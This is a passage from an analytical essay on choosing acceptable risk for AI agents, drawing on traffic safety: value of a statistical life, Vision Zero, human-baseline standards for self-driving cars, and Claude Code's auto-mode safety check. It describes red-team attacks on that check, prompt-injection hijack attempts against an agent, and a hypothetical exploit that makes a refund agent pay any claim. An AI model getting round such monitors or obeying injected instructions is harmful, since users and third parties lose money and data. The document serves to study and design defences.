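The most familiar objection to using the value of a statistical life (VSL) is that it depends on income. People with less money can pay less for safety, so a VSL based on their own choices is lower. A road authority that used a separate VSL for each district would build its safest roads in the richest suburbs. Governments avoid this problem within a country by using one figure for everybody, but the figures still differ between countries. Economists who defend the difference argue that a poor country forced to spend $14.2 million per life saved on its roads would have to give up things its people want more, including cheaper ways of saving lives. This argument is good when a country is spending its own money on its own safety, but much weaker when a company in a rich country saves money by exposing people in a poor one to its agent's mistakes.

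A single figure also treats deaths at every age alike, which not everyone accepts. In April 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) issued guidance that set the value per statistical life for children at about $26 million, twice the figure for adults. The CPSC announced the guidance in *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024), after a public consultation that drew eight comments. In *New CPSC Guidance Will Double the Value*, Commissioner Trumka said he expected more protective rules to follow at the commission and across the government.

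The commission withdrew the guidance on February 24, 2026. In its Federal Register notice (2026), it objected that the evidence came from only four surveys, none about product safety, with respondents such as parents in Milan and in Orlando, Florida. The guidance also halved the value assigned to a person's life at 18. The commission worried that rules to protect older people might receive less priority, and that doubling the figure for children would look like a way to justify rules it already wanted. It argued that it can still give children special attention, but should do so openly instead of "placing a thumb on the benefit-cost scale".

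The commission's evidence was thin, and even some supporters of a higher VSL for children had told it so. But a uniform VSL is also an ethical choice. Counting years of life instead of lives would give children more weight and old people less. When the Environmental Protection Agency used a lower value for people over 65 in 2003, the public outcry was so strong that agencies have avoided using lower values for older people since.

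The most important objection for AI agents is that the people who gain may not be the people who bear the risk. The $142 in the definition is what a person would pay to reduce her own risk, but setting a speed limit this way applies the same price to risks that some people impose on others. Van Benthem estimated that fumes from the faster traffic raised the chance of a fetal death in the third trimester by about 9 percent among mothers living near the affected freeways in California. Many of the drivers who saved time did not live near those freeways.

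Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead, and that over many decisions most people win more often than they lose. But the winners rarely compensate the losers, and they can't compensate the dead. The second argument fails for someone who lives beside the freeway year after year. A ceiling on individual risk, like the British one, limits how much danger others can shift onto her, but it doesn't settle whether she should have had a say in the decision.

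### Refunds and addresses

The method works well for the online shop's refunds because mistakes are frequent and the losses are already measured in money. Suppose an employee needs two minutes to check a refund and costs the shop $30 an hour. Checking a year's 20,000 refunds of up to $50 would cost $20,000 and save at most the $6,000 the shop now loses on mistakes, so the agent should pay these refunds without asking.

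Larger refunds might come out the other way. Suppose the agent gets 1 in 50 wrong between $50 and $100, the average loss is $75, and an employee would catch four out of five of these mistakes. A check still costs $1 but now saves an average of $1.20, so it is worth making. In general, the agent should act alone when

chance of a mistake × loss × share of mistakes a reviewer would catch < cost of a review.

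The manager can estimate each of these from the shop's records and a sample of checked refunds. With these figures she would keep the limit at $50, rather than the $80 she got from the 85th percentile of past approvals. If she also counted 25 cents for the customer's wait, the review would cost more than it saved and the limit would rise to $100. The choice is close, and a wrong answer would cost the shop only a few cents per refund.

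The same formula is almost useless for the risk that the agent discloses customer data. Suppose the manager thinks the agent will give a customer's address to a dangerous stranger between once a year and once a century, and that each disclosure has between a 1 in 100 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a killing. With a VSL of $14.2 million, the expected cost is $142,000 a year at the worst end of both ranges and $1.42 a year at the best. A filter that costs $5,000 a year could be well worth buying or a waste of money, and it could take decades for the shop to see enough cases to tell.

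Even this calculation leaves out the fear of a woman who survives but has to move house. Economists have far fewer estimates for such fear than for deaths, and an analyst who has no price for a harm may count it as zero. Leaving out a harm can reverse the answer, as it did on the freeways, where the higher limit looked defensible until someone counted the injuries and fumes. USDOT asks grant applicants to describe any benefits they can't price and, where possible, to give the benefits' size and timing. A deployer could do the same for its agent's harms, but it would still have to weigh them by judgement.

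The ALARP questions are more useful here. The shop can ask what else it could do to keep addresses private. One option is to stop the agent from putting a delivery address in any message, so customers who have forgotten where they sent a gift would have to log in to look. That inconvenience is so small that the manager can adopt the precaution without knowing whether the risk costs $1.42 a year or $142,000.

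### A price on extinction

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies the value of a statistical life (VSL) to a far larger and more uncertain harm, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction. He starts from a VSL of $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the $85,000 the US economy produces per person in a year. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

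How much to spend also depends on whether the spending works. In Jones's model, the best level of spending satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where *s* is the share of income that goes on reducing the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the risk, and *V* is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With η at 0.01, which Jones considers cautious, and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018. Society should then spend about 1.8 percent of its income.

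His full model assumes a baseline risk of 1 percent, faced once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The model gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If the model gives some weight to one future generation as large as the present one, the best level of spending rises to 29.5 percent of GDP.

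Nobody has measured how well such spending works, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with a wide range of values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 percent, and it was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations. In 33 percent it was zero, mostly because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. If the risk is assumed to be 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, and the other baseline values stay the same, the best share is zero.

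The averages therefore depend on the ranges Jones chose, which are judgements. The calculation also takes the price people put on small risks to themselves and applies it to a risk a thousand times larger that everyone would face at once. Jones's model partly allows for this, because each further dollar spent on safety hurts more as consumption falls. His results give a government that believes the risk is near 1 percent a strong reason to spend a substantial amount on safety. He assumes that companies will develop the technology, so he calculates how much to spend on safety, not what level of extinction risk is acceptable.

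## Vision Zero and designing for survivable mistakes

Both the 85th-percentile rule and cost-benefit analysis can lead to a speed limit at which planners expect some people to die. In October 1997 the Swedish parliament passed Government Bill 1996/97:137, under which no number of such deaths is acceptable. The policy, called Vision Zero, aims in the long term for nobody to be killed or seriously injured in road traffic. Engineers pursue this goal by designing roads and cars so that people survive ordinary mistakes.

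### What Sweden adopted

A ministry memorandum set out the reasoning before the bill. *The Vision Zero and its Consequences* (Belin, Johansson and colleagues, 1997) includes an extract that compares roads with other transport. In Sweden in the early 1990s, 44.6 pedestrians and 5.8 car drivers died per billion kilometres travelled, compared with 0.07 people on trains and none on commercial airlines. Engineers in rail and aviation had assumed operators would make errors and built systems to stop those errors from killing anyone, whereas road rules relied on people always making the right decision.

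The memorandum states that "It can never be ethically acceptable that people are killed or seriously injured" on the roads. A planner can't defend a death by pointing to the time other drivers saved. Crashes are acceptable if nobody suffers lasting harm. *Vision Zero* (Tingvall and Haworth, 1999) points out that a safe junction may even have more crashes than a less safe one. For example, drivers tend to collide more often at roundabouts than at traffic lights, but at lower speeds, so fewer people die.

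Vision Zero also shifts ultimate responsibility for road safety to road authorities, carmakers and others who design the system. Drivers must still obey the rules, but if they fail to because they don't know the rules, don't accept them or can't follow them, the designers must take further steps. A court can still punish a drunk driver who kills someone, but engineers should also look for ways to keep drunk drivers' cars from starting. One is an alcohol interlock, a device that tests a driver's breath before the engine will run.

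This responsibility is mostly moral. *Nollvisionen*, Belin and Tillgren's study of how the policy fared, concluded that Sweden had only minimally achieved its goal of making designers legally responsible.

### From the human body to a speed limit

To set a speed limit under Vision Zero, an engineer starts with the hardest impact a person can take without lasting injury. She then lists the types of crash the road's layout allows, and sets the limit at the highest speed at which none of them would hit a person harder than that.

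A car's kinetic energy is ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed, so raising the speed from 30 to 50 km/h nearly triples the energy. The danger can grow even faster, because the body withstands small forces well and then fails over a fairly narrow range of larger ones. Between 20 and 30 mph, the energy slightly more than doubles, but a pedestrian's risk of death becomes nine times as high, according to European estimates cited by the NTSB.

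Tingvall and Haworth proposed these maximum speeds for the long term, assuming the best vehicle designs and that everyone wears a seat belt:

| Type of road | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| Cars and pedestrians can collide | 30 km/h (19 mph) |
| Cars can hit each other from the side | 50 km/h (31 mph) |
| Cars can collide head-on | 70 km/h (43 mph) |
| Cars can hit only the road's own structures | 100 km/h (62 mph) or more |

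Vision Zero allows drivers to go faster only after the road is made safe enough for the higher speed. A city that wants traffic to move at 50 km/h where people cross must first separate pedestrians from vehicles, for instance with a footbridge. On a country road, a barrier between the two directions prevents head-on crashes and could justify raising the limit from 70 to 100 km/h.

The table assumes that a car crashes at its full travelling speed. This is less pessimistic than it sounds, because a driver who takes one second to react covers almost 14 metres at 50 km/h before braking. If a child steps out 14 metres ahead, the car hits her at nearly 50 km/h. At 30 km/h on a dry road, the same driver stops after about 13 metres.

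The method still requires someone to choose a tolerable risk. The Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025) notes that researchers can't identify a speed with exactly zero risk, so most studies call a speed safe if a crash at that speed carries a 10 percent risk of death or serious injury. *Proposed Speed Limits for the 2030 Motor Vehicle*, by Rizzi, Boström and colleagues, cites American data that put the risk of serious injury in a head-on crash at 1 percent at 28 km/h, 10 percent at 53 km/h and 50 percent at 76 km/h. An engineer who accepted only a 1 percent risk instead of 10 percent would have to cut the impact speed almost in half.

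Rizzi and colleagues also describe the 1999 speeds as aspirations, because researchers then lacked the data to test them. Their panel of seven experts set the acceptable speed for hitting a pedestrian at zero, since even a slow impact can throw someone hard onto the road. They still recommended 40 km/h for city streets with mixed traffic and clear views, because they expected cars built from 2030 to brake automatically in time. Where pedestrians have priority, they recommended 5 to 7 km/h.

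### What happened to road deaths

Swedish road deaths have fallen by more than 60 percent since parliament adopted the policy, but not steadily:

| Year | Road deaths in Sweden |
|---|---|
| 1989 | 904 |
| 1995 | 572 |
| 1996 | About 540 |
| 2003 | 519 (preliminary) |
| 2020 | 204 |
| 2025 | 203 |

The government's first target was to halve deaths from their 1996 level to at most 270 by 2007. Trafikverket, the Swedish Transport Administration, describes progress by 2003 as unsatisfactory. The next target, at most 220 deaths in 2020, was meant to be another halving, which implies a starting level of about 440. Sweden met that target. The 2025 death toll was the lowest since the Second World War, according to the official statistics in Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026). A small part of the fall may be due to a change in counting, because the figures have excluded suicides since 2010.

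Sweden's steepest early fall in road deaths, 37 percent between 1989 and 1995, came before Vision Zero existed. Belin and colleagues attributed it mainly to traffic that had stopped growing and to a drop in the number of young drivers, partly because petrol cost more. Between 2012 and 2021, deaths fell by about as much in Sweden (26 percent) as in the European Union (25 percent), according to the European Commission (2024). Several other EU countries have adopted similar policies, though, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened without them.

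*Government Status Report, Sweden 2023* (Rizzi, Fredriksson and Krafft, 2023) attributes much of the fall in road deaths between 2007 and 2020 to lower average speeds, safer cars, more driving on divided roads and more use of seat belts. Vision Zero calls for slower traffic and divided roads, so it probably deserves some of the credit. But cars were becoming safer across Europe anyway, and the pandemic reduced traffic in 2020.

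The same researchers report a classification of fatal crashes from 2016 to 2018. In up to 69 percent of them, someone made a mistake and the crash was too violent for the protection that the car and road provided. Deliberate, gross rule-breaking, usually extreme speeding, accounted for up to 18 percent. This supports designing for mistakes, although the analysts counted minor speeding as a mistake.

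Cities have had very different results. *How Helsinki cut traffic deaths to zero with smart planning* (Heinz, 2025) reported that the Finnish capital, with almost 690,000 people, had gone twelve months without a traffic death. Helsinki had decided in 2019 to cut its general speed limit to 30 km/h, and it also installed 70 new speed cameras. A city traffic engineer quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Helsinki* said many factors contributed, with speed limits among the most important. Luck may have helped too. A city that averages four deaths a year has about a 1 in 55 chance of a year with none, and a city that averages two has about a 1 in 7 chance. Helsinki's roads have become very safe, but one year without a death doesn't mean deaths there have ended.

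New York adopted Vision Zero in 2014. Road deaths there had started falling long before then and stopped falling in 2018, according to SparkyData's *New York's roads are safe only by American standards* (2026). The city's road death rate was 1.3 times London's in 2007–2009 and 2.4 times London's in 2022–2024. Kim's *Blood on the streets* (2026) reported at least 18 cyclists killed in New York by late August 2026, up from 10 in the same period of 2025. San Francisco also adopted Vision Zero in 2014. In August 2026, Streetsblog San Francisco's *Vision Zero* section covered a city report that showed more severe crashes than in 2014.

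Advocates in both cities blame a lack of rebuilt streets. New York City's new plan, *Vision Zero Reimagined* (2026), credits the policy with saving lives and promises 15 mph limits at up to 2,300 school sites. But the first of its eight goals is to remove dangerous drivers, and street design comes fifth. American and European cities differ in many other ways, so these cases can't prove that rebuilding streets explains the different results. They do show that a city can adopt the Vision Zero goal and still have as many serious crashes as before.

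### Is zero the wrong goal?

Critics have called the goal unrealistic since Swedish officials first consulted on it, and the government's modelling partly supports them. Rizzi, Fredriksson and Krafft estimated that about 35 people would still die on Sweden's roads in 2050 even if the country used every known measure, with every driver sober, belted and within the speed limit. If the roads were as safe as trains, about five would die. The estimate leaves out fully automated cars, which might prevent more deaths.

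A goal can be useful even if people can get closer to it but never reach it. Police forces don't aim for an economically optimal number of murders, although nobody expects murders to stop. Officials can still compromise when the goal is zero, but they have to treat each compromise as temporary and keep looking for a way to end it.

However, a road authority can't tell from a goal of zero what to do this year, so Sweden also sets interim targets. The current target is at most 133 deaths in 2030, which Trafikanalys (2025) called realistic if current trends continue. Deaths would have to fall by about 8 percent a year from 203 in 2025 to meet it, but in 2025 they fell by 5 percent. These targets work much like risk thresholds, except that Sweden plans to replace each with a lower one.

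The Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik raised a different objection in 1999, that eliminating one cause of death could cost so much that more people die of other causes. He argued partly that people in richer societies live longer, so wasting money on roads shortens lives. That link is too uncertain to convert a road budget into a number of deaths. But the simpler point, that money spent on road barriers can't also be spent on hospitals, still holds.

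Sweden does consider costs in practice. The 1997 memorandum valued preventing a death at SEK 12.9 million. The plan for 2050 calls for dividing fast roads with barriers if they carry more than 2,000 vehicles a day, while quieter ones get cameras, rumble strips and a limit of 80 km/h. This reflects a judgment that barriers on the quieter roads aren't worth the money yet. Under Vision Zero, planners therefore need cost comparisons to decide what to do first, but they can't use them to declare the remaining deaths acceptable.

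Others object that the policy is paternalistic because it stops adults from choosing their own risks. This objection is weak against speed limits and alcohol interlocks, which mainly protect other people, but stronger against compulsory helmets and seat belts, which mostly protect the wearer. In up to 26 percent of the fatal crashes from 2016 to 2018, the person who died would have survived with a belt or helmet. A government that requires people to wear them therefore has to defend some paternalism.

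### Limiting what an agent's mistake can do

A deployer can use the same method to set an agent's permissions without knowing how often the agent makes mistakes. For each type of action, she asks what the worst foreseeable mistake would do and how much harm the person affected could absorb. She then restricts the action until the mistake would do less harm than that. This is especially useful when the agent is too new for its record to show how often it does harm.

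The shop's $50 refund limit caps the size of each mistake but not the number of mistakes. If someone finds wording that makes the model pay any refund and submits 10,000 claims overnight, the shop could lose $500,000. It normally pays about 55 refunds a day, averaging $30 each, for a total of $1,650. If the shop could lose $2,500 in a day without serious trouble, the manager can have the agent pay refunds from a separate account and top it up to $2,500 each morning. A thief could then take at most $2,500 before an employee has a chance to notice, however often such flaws turn up. But after a product recall, the account may be empty by noon, and honest customers will have to wait.

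A spending limit has to work even when the agent fails. If the agent is only instructed not to spend more than $2,500, a message that tricks it into paying might also trick it into ignoring the instruction. Keeping only $2,500 in the account limits the loss even then, much as a crash barrier limits the harm when a driver makes a mistake.

The manager could write her own version of Tingvall and Haworth's table:

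| Where the agent works | Worst foreseeable mistake | What it may do alone |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the stock list, with no outside connection | It ruins the copy | Anything |
| The live stock list, with hourly backups it can't reach | The shop loses an hour of changes | Edit entries |
| A refund account holding $2,500 | The shop loses $2,500 | Pay refunds until the money runs out |
| Email, with access to customers' addresses | A dangerous stranger learns where someone lives | Draft messages for approval |

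As on the roads, better separation allows more freedom. An agent that breaks a copy of the stock list ten times a day may be acceptable if it gets the work done. But if the copy contains a password for the live system, the agent may be able to reach that system too. Backups also have limits, since restoring the stock list won't bring back a parcel that has already left. If the warehouse holds each order for an hour, someone can cancel a mistaken one before it ships.

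The method also affects what the shop does after something goes wrong. If an employee approves a harmful email without reading it, a manager following Vision Zero would assume that someone will do it again, and change the system so that the next careless approval does less damage. She would do this rather than tell everyone to be more careful, which is how road authorities traditionally responded to crashes.

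### Harms without a safe size

Some harms are not safe at any size. Disclosing one address can get a woman killed, so a cap of ten disclosures a day would not protect her. The expert panel faced the same problem with pedestrians when it set the acceptable impact speed at zero, so the only option left was to prevent the collision. The shop can similarly prevent the agent from disclosing addresses by never showing it one. The agent passes an order number to a separate program, which prints the delivery label.

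That solution fails when the work requires disclosure. An agent that books transport for hospital patients has to tell drivers where the patients live. Its deployer can limit each message to one patient and one approved transport company, but the agent may still send the wrong address or pick the wrong recipient. The deployer still needs an estimate of how often that will happen and a decision about how much is tolerable, just as she would without Vision Zero.

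Engineers also know much more about what a body can survive than deployers know about how much harm a disclosure will do. A crash at a given speed does broadly similar damage to most people, though older people are more fragile. A disclosed home address is harmless if a courier reads it but may be deadly if a violent former husband does. The deployer often can't tell from the agent's action who will read it.

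Small harms can also add up without any one of them reaching a limit. Vision Zero concentrates on deaths and serious injuries, and some critics object that minor injuries cause a great deal of suffering in total. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly refuses 1 in 50 valid claims from customers who write poor English. If these customers make 5,000 valid claims a year for $30 each, 100 customers lose a total of $3,000. The shop could reverse any of these refusals, and they don't trigger the cap on the refund account because the agent is paying out too little. If 1,000 shops use the same model with the same results, 100,000 customers lose $3 million a year. Someone would have to count the wrong refusals and compare them with those that human employees make to discover this.

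## Requiring an agent to be no worse than a person

A common rule for accepting a machine is that it must do no more harm than people do at the same task, a level called the human baseline. Suppose a shop's agent wrongly refuses 1 in 50 valid claims from customers who write poor English. The agent is an improvement if the employees who used to handle these claims wrongly refused 1 in 20, but not if they refused 1 in 100.

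The rule is attractive because nobody has to put a price on a death or decide how many deaths are tolerable. People already live with the harm that drivers and employees do, so a machine that does less harm should be welcome. But someone still has to decide which people to compare the machine with, and transport authorities have given several answers.

### At least as safe as what?

The French version compares machines with other machines. A 2017 decree requires designers to make a new tram or metro line at least as safe overall for passengers, staff and third parties as existing or comparable lines. Engineers often call this principle GAMAB, from the French for "at least as good overall". French officials now call it GAME, for "at least equivalent overall".

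"Overall" means that a designer can offset a weakness in one part of the system with a strength in another, but only within limits. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the state's technical service for ski lifts and urban rail, rules out offsetting a higher risk of derailments or fires with a lower risk of hitting pedestrians. A city also can't count the lives saved when people switch from cars to the tram, since that would lower the safety of future lines. The baseline rises over time because designers must take account of advances in engineering practice.

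Self-driving cars are usually compared with human drivers. In 2017 an ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry concluded that authorities should license automated driving only if it promised "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission called this a positive balance of risks. Koopman and Widen (2024) report in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that German carmakers have used this standard as their guide to acceptable safety ever since.

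Britain has chosen a stricter comparison than the average driver. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles with two aims: self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and British roads should be safer with them than without them. Careful drivers are safer than average because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

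The government published ten draft principles on June 17, 2026, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation ran until September, and the government plans to put the final text to Parliament in 2027, according to the transport minister's statement, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026). Ministers can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses have approved the text. A United Nations forum also adopted a similar standard in June 2026. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that automated driving must match or exceed a competent human driver, and that China, the European Union and the United States support the rules.

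The British draft sets no numerical safety target. Some people had suggested requiring self-driving cars to have a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department for Transport replied that early trials would be too small to show whether a car met such a target, that crash rates vary between types of road, and that collision statistics arrive only after officials have authorised the car. Officials would instead judge whether a car behaves as a careful driver would, for example by anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather.

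The department assumes that a car that drives carefully in tests will have the safety record of a careful driver. A person who passes a driving test can usually cope with situations the test didn't cover, but a machine might not. In the department's summary of 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence, also called *Automated vehicles* (2026), some respondents warned that automated vehicles vary less than people and so might be consistently wrong in certain situations.

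Even so, judging the agent's behaviour would help the shop with rare harms such as leaked addresses, because the manager can check whether the agent refuses to give out an address whenever a careful employee would refuse.

### Deploying a car that is only slightly safer

In a 2017 report, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, argued against waiting until automated cars are nearly perfect to deploy them. Koopman and Widen say the report popularised the idea that society should deploy these cars once they are 10 percent safer than human drivers.

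Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year, and automated cars could take over a quarter of the driving with 10 percent fewer deaths per mile. They would save 1,000 lives a year. If regulators wait ten years for cars that are 90 percent safer, 10,000 people will die whom the earlier cars would have saved. Waiting has no benefit if the cars would have improved just as quickly on the road.

That condition is open to dispute. Experience from cars in use helps engineers improve them, but a company that already has permission to sell its cars may feel less pressure to make them safer. Early crashes could also turn the public against the technology. A test car killed someone in 2018, far sooner than the record of human drivers would suggest. Taken further, the same reasoning would justify allowing cars that are more dangerous than human drivers for a few years if that brought safer ones sooner.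 Koopman and Widen call such a choice ethically controversial because today's road users would bear the extra risk for the benefit of later ones.

The best-documented robotaxis are well over 10 percent safer than human drivers. The Department for Transport cites research by the American company Waymo on 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025 with nobody at the wheel. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians, and 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92 percent fewer claims for bodily injury than among drivers in general. Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* reports that Waymo has more recently claimed to be roughly eight to twelve times safer than people.

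These results make a strong case that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do, but they cover one company and say much less about deaths. Americans drive about 74 million miles for each road death, so average drivers would have caused 0.77 deaths over Waymo's 56.7 million miles. A fleet no safer than they are would have had a 46 percent chance of causing none. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, wrote that no company yet had enough data for a credible conclusion about fatality rates. His essay is *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*

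The comparison can also make the machine look safer than it is. A new robotaxi on city streets in good weather has advantages over an average driver in a twelve-year-old car on a snowy country road. In Pennsylvania, deaths per mile vary fivefold by road type alone. Koopman and Widen also describe a "risk subsidy", in which added safety equipment hides the harm done by automation. After adjustment for other differences, early users of one driving feature crashed about 11 percent more often with it on than off. Their cars still looked much safer than the national fleet, most of which lacked the same safety equipment.

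The shop could make the same mistake. Suppose it gives the agent an automatic check against delivery records, and the agent makes 100 wrong refunds a year where employees made 300. If employees with the same check would make only 80, the improvement comes from the check, and using the agent instead of employees adds 20 wrong refunds a year.

### A coding agent and its average user

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic used a human baseline to decide how much freedom to give Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. In manual mode, the agent shows the user a permission prompt, which asks for approval before it acts. In auto mode, a separate automatic check reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or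 twenty in a session, the agent goes back to permission prompts.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company tested whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". Users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. This rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, since most commands are harmless. But many users had stopped reviewing commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

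To find out whether people would approve a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though the command never ran.

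The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The automatic check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic's figures for where they disagreed allow a fuller breakdown:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The miss rate, the share of harmful actions that a reviewer lets through, was about 86 percent for the testers and 11 percent for the check. Having testers review the commands that the check allowed would have added almost nothing, because they caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous ones it missed. Testers also got worse as they answered more prompts, stopping about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed level.

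Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common such harm is overall.

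Two outside companies also tested the check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with artificial cases designed to get past it. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack each of three Claude models in auto mode by putting malicious instructions in material the agent read, and never succeeded. Without the check, an average of 0.09 percent of attempts worked against the latest models, so most of that result came from the models' own resistance.

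On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, unless the customer had already chosen another setting. Large organisations and customers using the model through cloud services still had to switch it on, though Anthropic planned to change their default too. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on individual and team plans.

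Anthropic designed the prompts, built the check and sells the agent, so it had an interest in the outcome. An outside test on ambiguous requests, published in April 2026, found a much higher miss rate. But the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is large enough that the check would probably still do better than an average user even if the experiment considerably overstated its performance.

### Average users and careful users

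Anthropic's check passed a test against average users, but the British legal standard for self-driving vehicles, if applied to it, would require a comparison with careful ones. Under the draft principles, any data on human drivers should come from people who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". A tester on her fiftieth prompt is more like a tired driver. Nobody has measured how many dangerous commands a careful reviewer would stop, but suppose it is 95 percent. Auto mode, which stops 89 percent, would then reduce harm compared with what users do now but still fail the British standard.

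The average user is the right comparison for predicting whether the check will reduce harm, since the check mostly replaces average users. But a third party whose data leaks because of a careless approval has no reason to accept the carelessness just because it is common. The careful user is a better guide to what that person can fairly expect. The British Act uses both standards and calls for careful driving and safer roads overall.

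The company that makes an agent can also influence how well users review what it proposes. Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it showed them for approval but only 3 percent of individual requests. The figures aren't directly comparable, because users may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, but they suggest that people review more closely when an agent asks about something they care about. The testers had little reason to be careful, since the code wasn't theirs and they lost nothing by a bad approval. A product with fewer and clearer prompts might have more careful users, and its automatic check would then have to beat a higher baseline.

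Anthropic didn't rely on the comparison for everything. It designed the check never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command herself. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, which is sound advice only if they read more carefully than the testers did.

The shop's manager could use the same method by writing 100 emails from invented customers who claim to have forgotten where they sent a gift, then giving them to both the agent and her employees without warning. If the employees disclose 12 addresses and the agent discloses 3, the agent does better than the average employee. If her most careful employee discloses none, how that person handles the emails could still show how to improve the agent.

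### Groups that an average hides

An agent can do less harm than people overall and more harm to some of them. Suppose the shop receives 20,000 valid claims a year, 5,000 of them from customers who write poor English, and employees wrongly refuse 1 in 100 from everybody. The agent refuses 1 in 50 from the customers with poor English and 1 in 500 from the rest:

| Who answers the claims | Wrong refusals, poor English | Wrong refusals, others | Total |
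|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Agent | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| Employees for poor English, agent for the rest | 50 | 30 | 80 |

The agent passes a test based on the total even though it doubles the number of wrong refusals for customers who already have trouble making themselves understood. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, raised the same concern about self-driving cars, warning that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences.

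Koopman gives an extreme example in which automated cars replace every human driver in the United States and yearly deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but all the dead are children hit in school crossings by cars running red lights. He argues that the public would reject this, and with good reason. He would therefore require automated cars to meet several conditions, including no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group, and would not let a good result on one make up for failure on another.

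A strict version of that condition would rule out the cars in his example, resulting in 30,000 more deaths a year. Regulators differ on how strict to be. A 2020 European Commission ethics report held that no category of road user should face more harm than before, whereas the British draft forbids only a "disproportionate" increase. Families for Safe Streets, an American group that supports crash victims, wants automated cars to be ten times safer than people on average and never worse in any of the conditions where they may operate.

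Deployers can often avoid the dilemma by withdrawing an agent from part of its work. The last row of the table shows what happens if employees answer the customers with poor English and the agent answers everyone else. No group is worse off than before, and the shop makes fewer mistakes than with either the employees or the agent alone. The manager has to look at the groups separately to find this option, because she would have no reason to search for it if she saw only the total of 130.

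### Baselines that move

A company or regulator may compare a new agent with the products already on sale instead of with people. Small increases in risk can then accumulate. If each version is 5 percent more dangerous than the last, and tests can't detect a difference that small, every version will pass. After twenty versions the risk will be 2.65 times what it was at the start.

Developers can also argue that their agent adds little danger because rivals already sell something similar. Each may be right about its own product while the total danger keeps growing, and no single decision will appear to cause the growth. A baseline fixed at a stated date would prevent this, since the twentieth version would face the same standard as the first. The French rule goes further by raising the standard as engineering improves.

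Human performance can also decline. If people review less carefully once they rely on automatic checks, a company that measures them again next year will hold its agent to a lower standard. A shop that replaces all its refund staff will have nobody left to measure, so the manager should record their error rate before they leave.

British ministers can revise the safety principles more easily than they can introduce them. The first version needs Parliament's approval, but a revision takes effect after 40 days unless either House objects. The Act limits how far ministers can lower the standard, because every revision must still aim for the level of safety that careful and competent drivers achieve.

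Even a fixed baseline, like any per-action limit, lets total harm grow with use. If automated cars are 20 percent safer per mile but cheap rides lead people to travel 30 percent further, deaths rise by 4 percent. Koopman therefore prefers to count deaths per head of population. The same calculation gives a rough limit for Claude Code. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the check did. If auto mode led agents to attempt more than eight times as many such commands, more would get through than before. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes, far below an eightfold increase. But an agent that runs all night does work that its user might never have started, so the increase could become much larger.

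### Work that nobody did before

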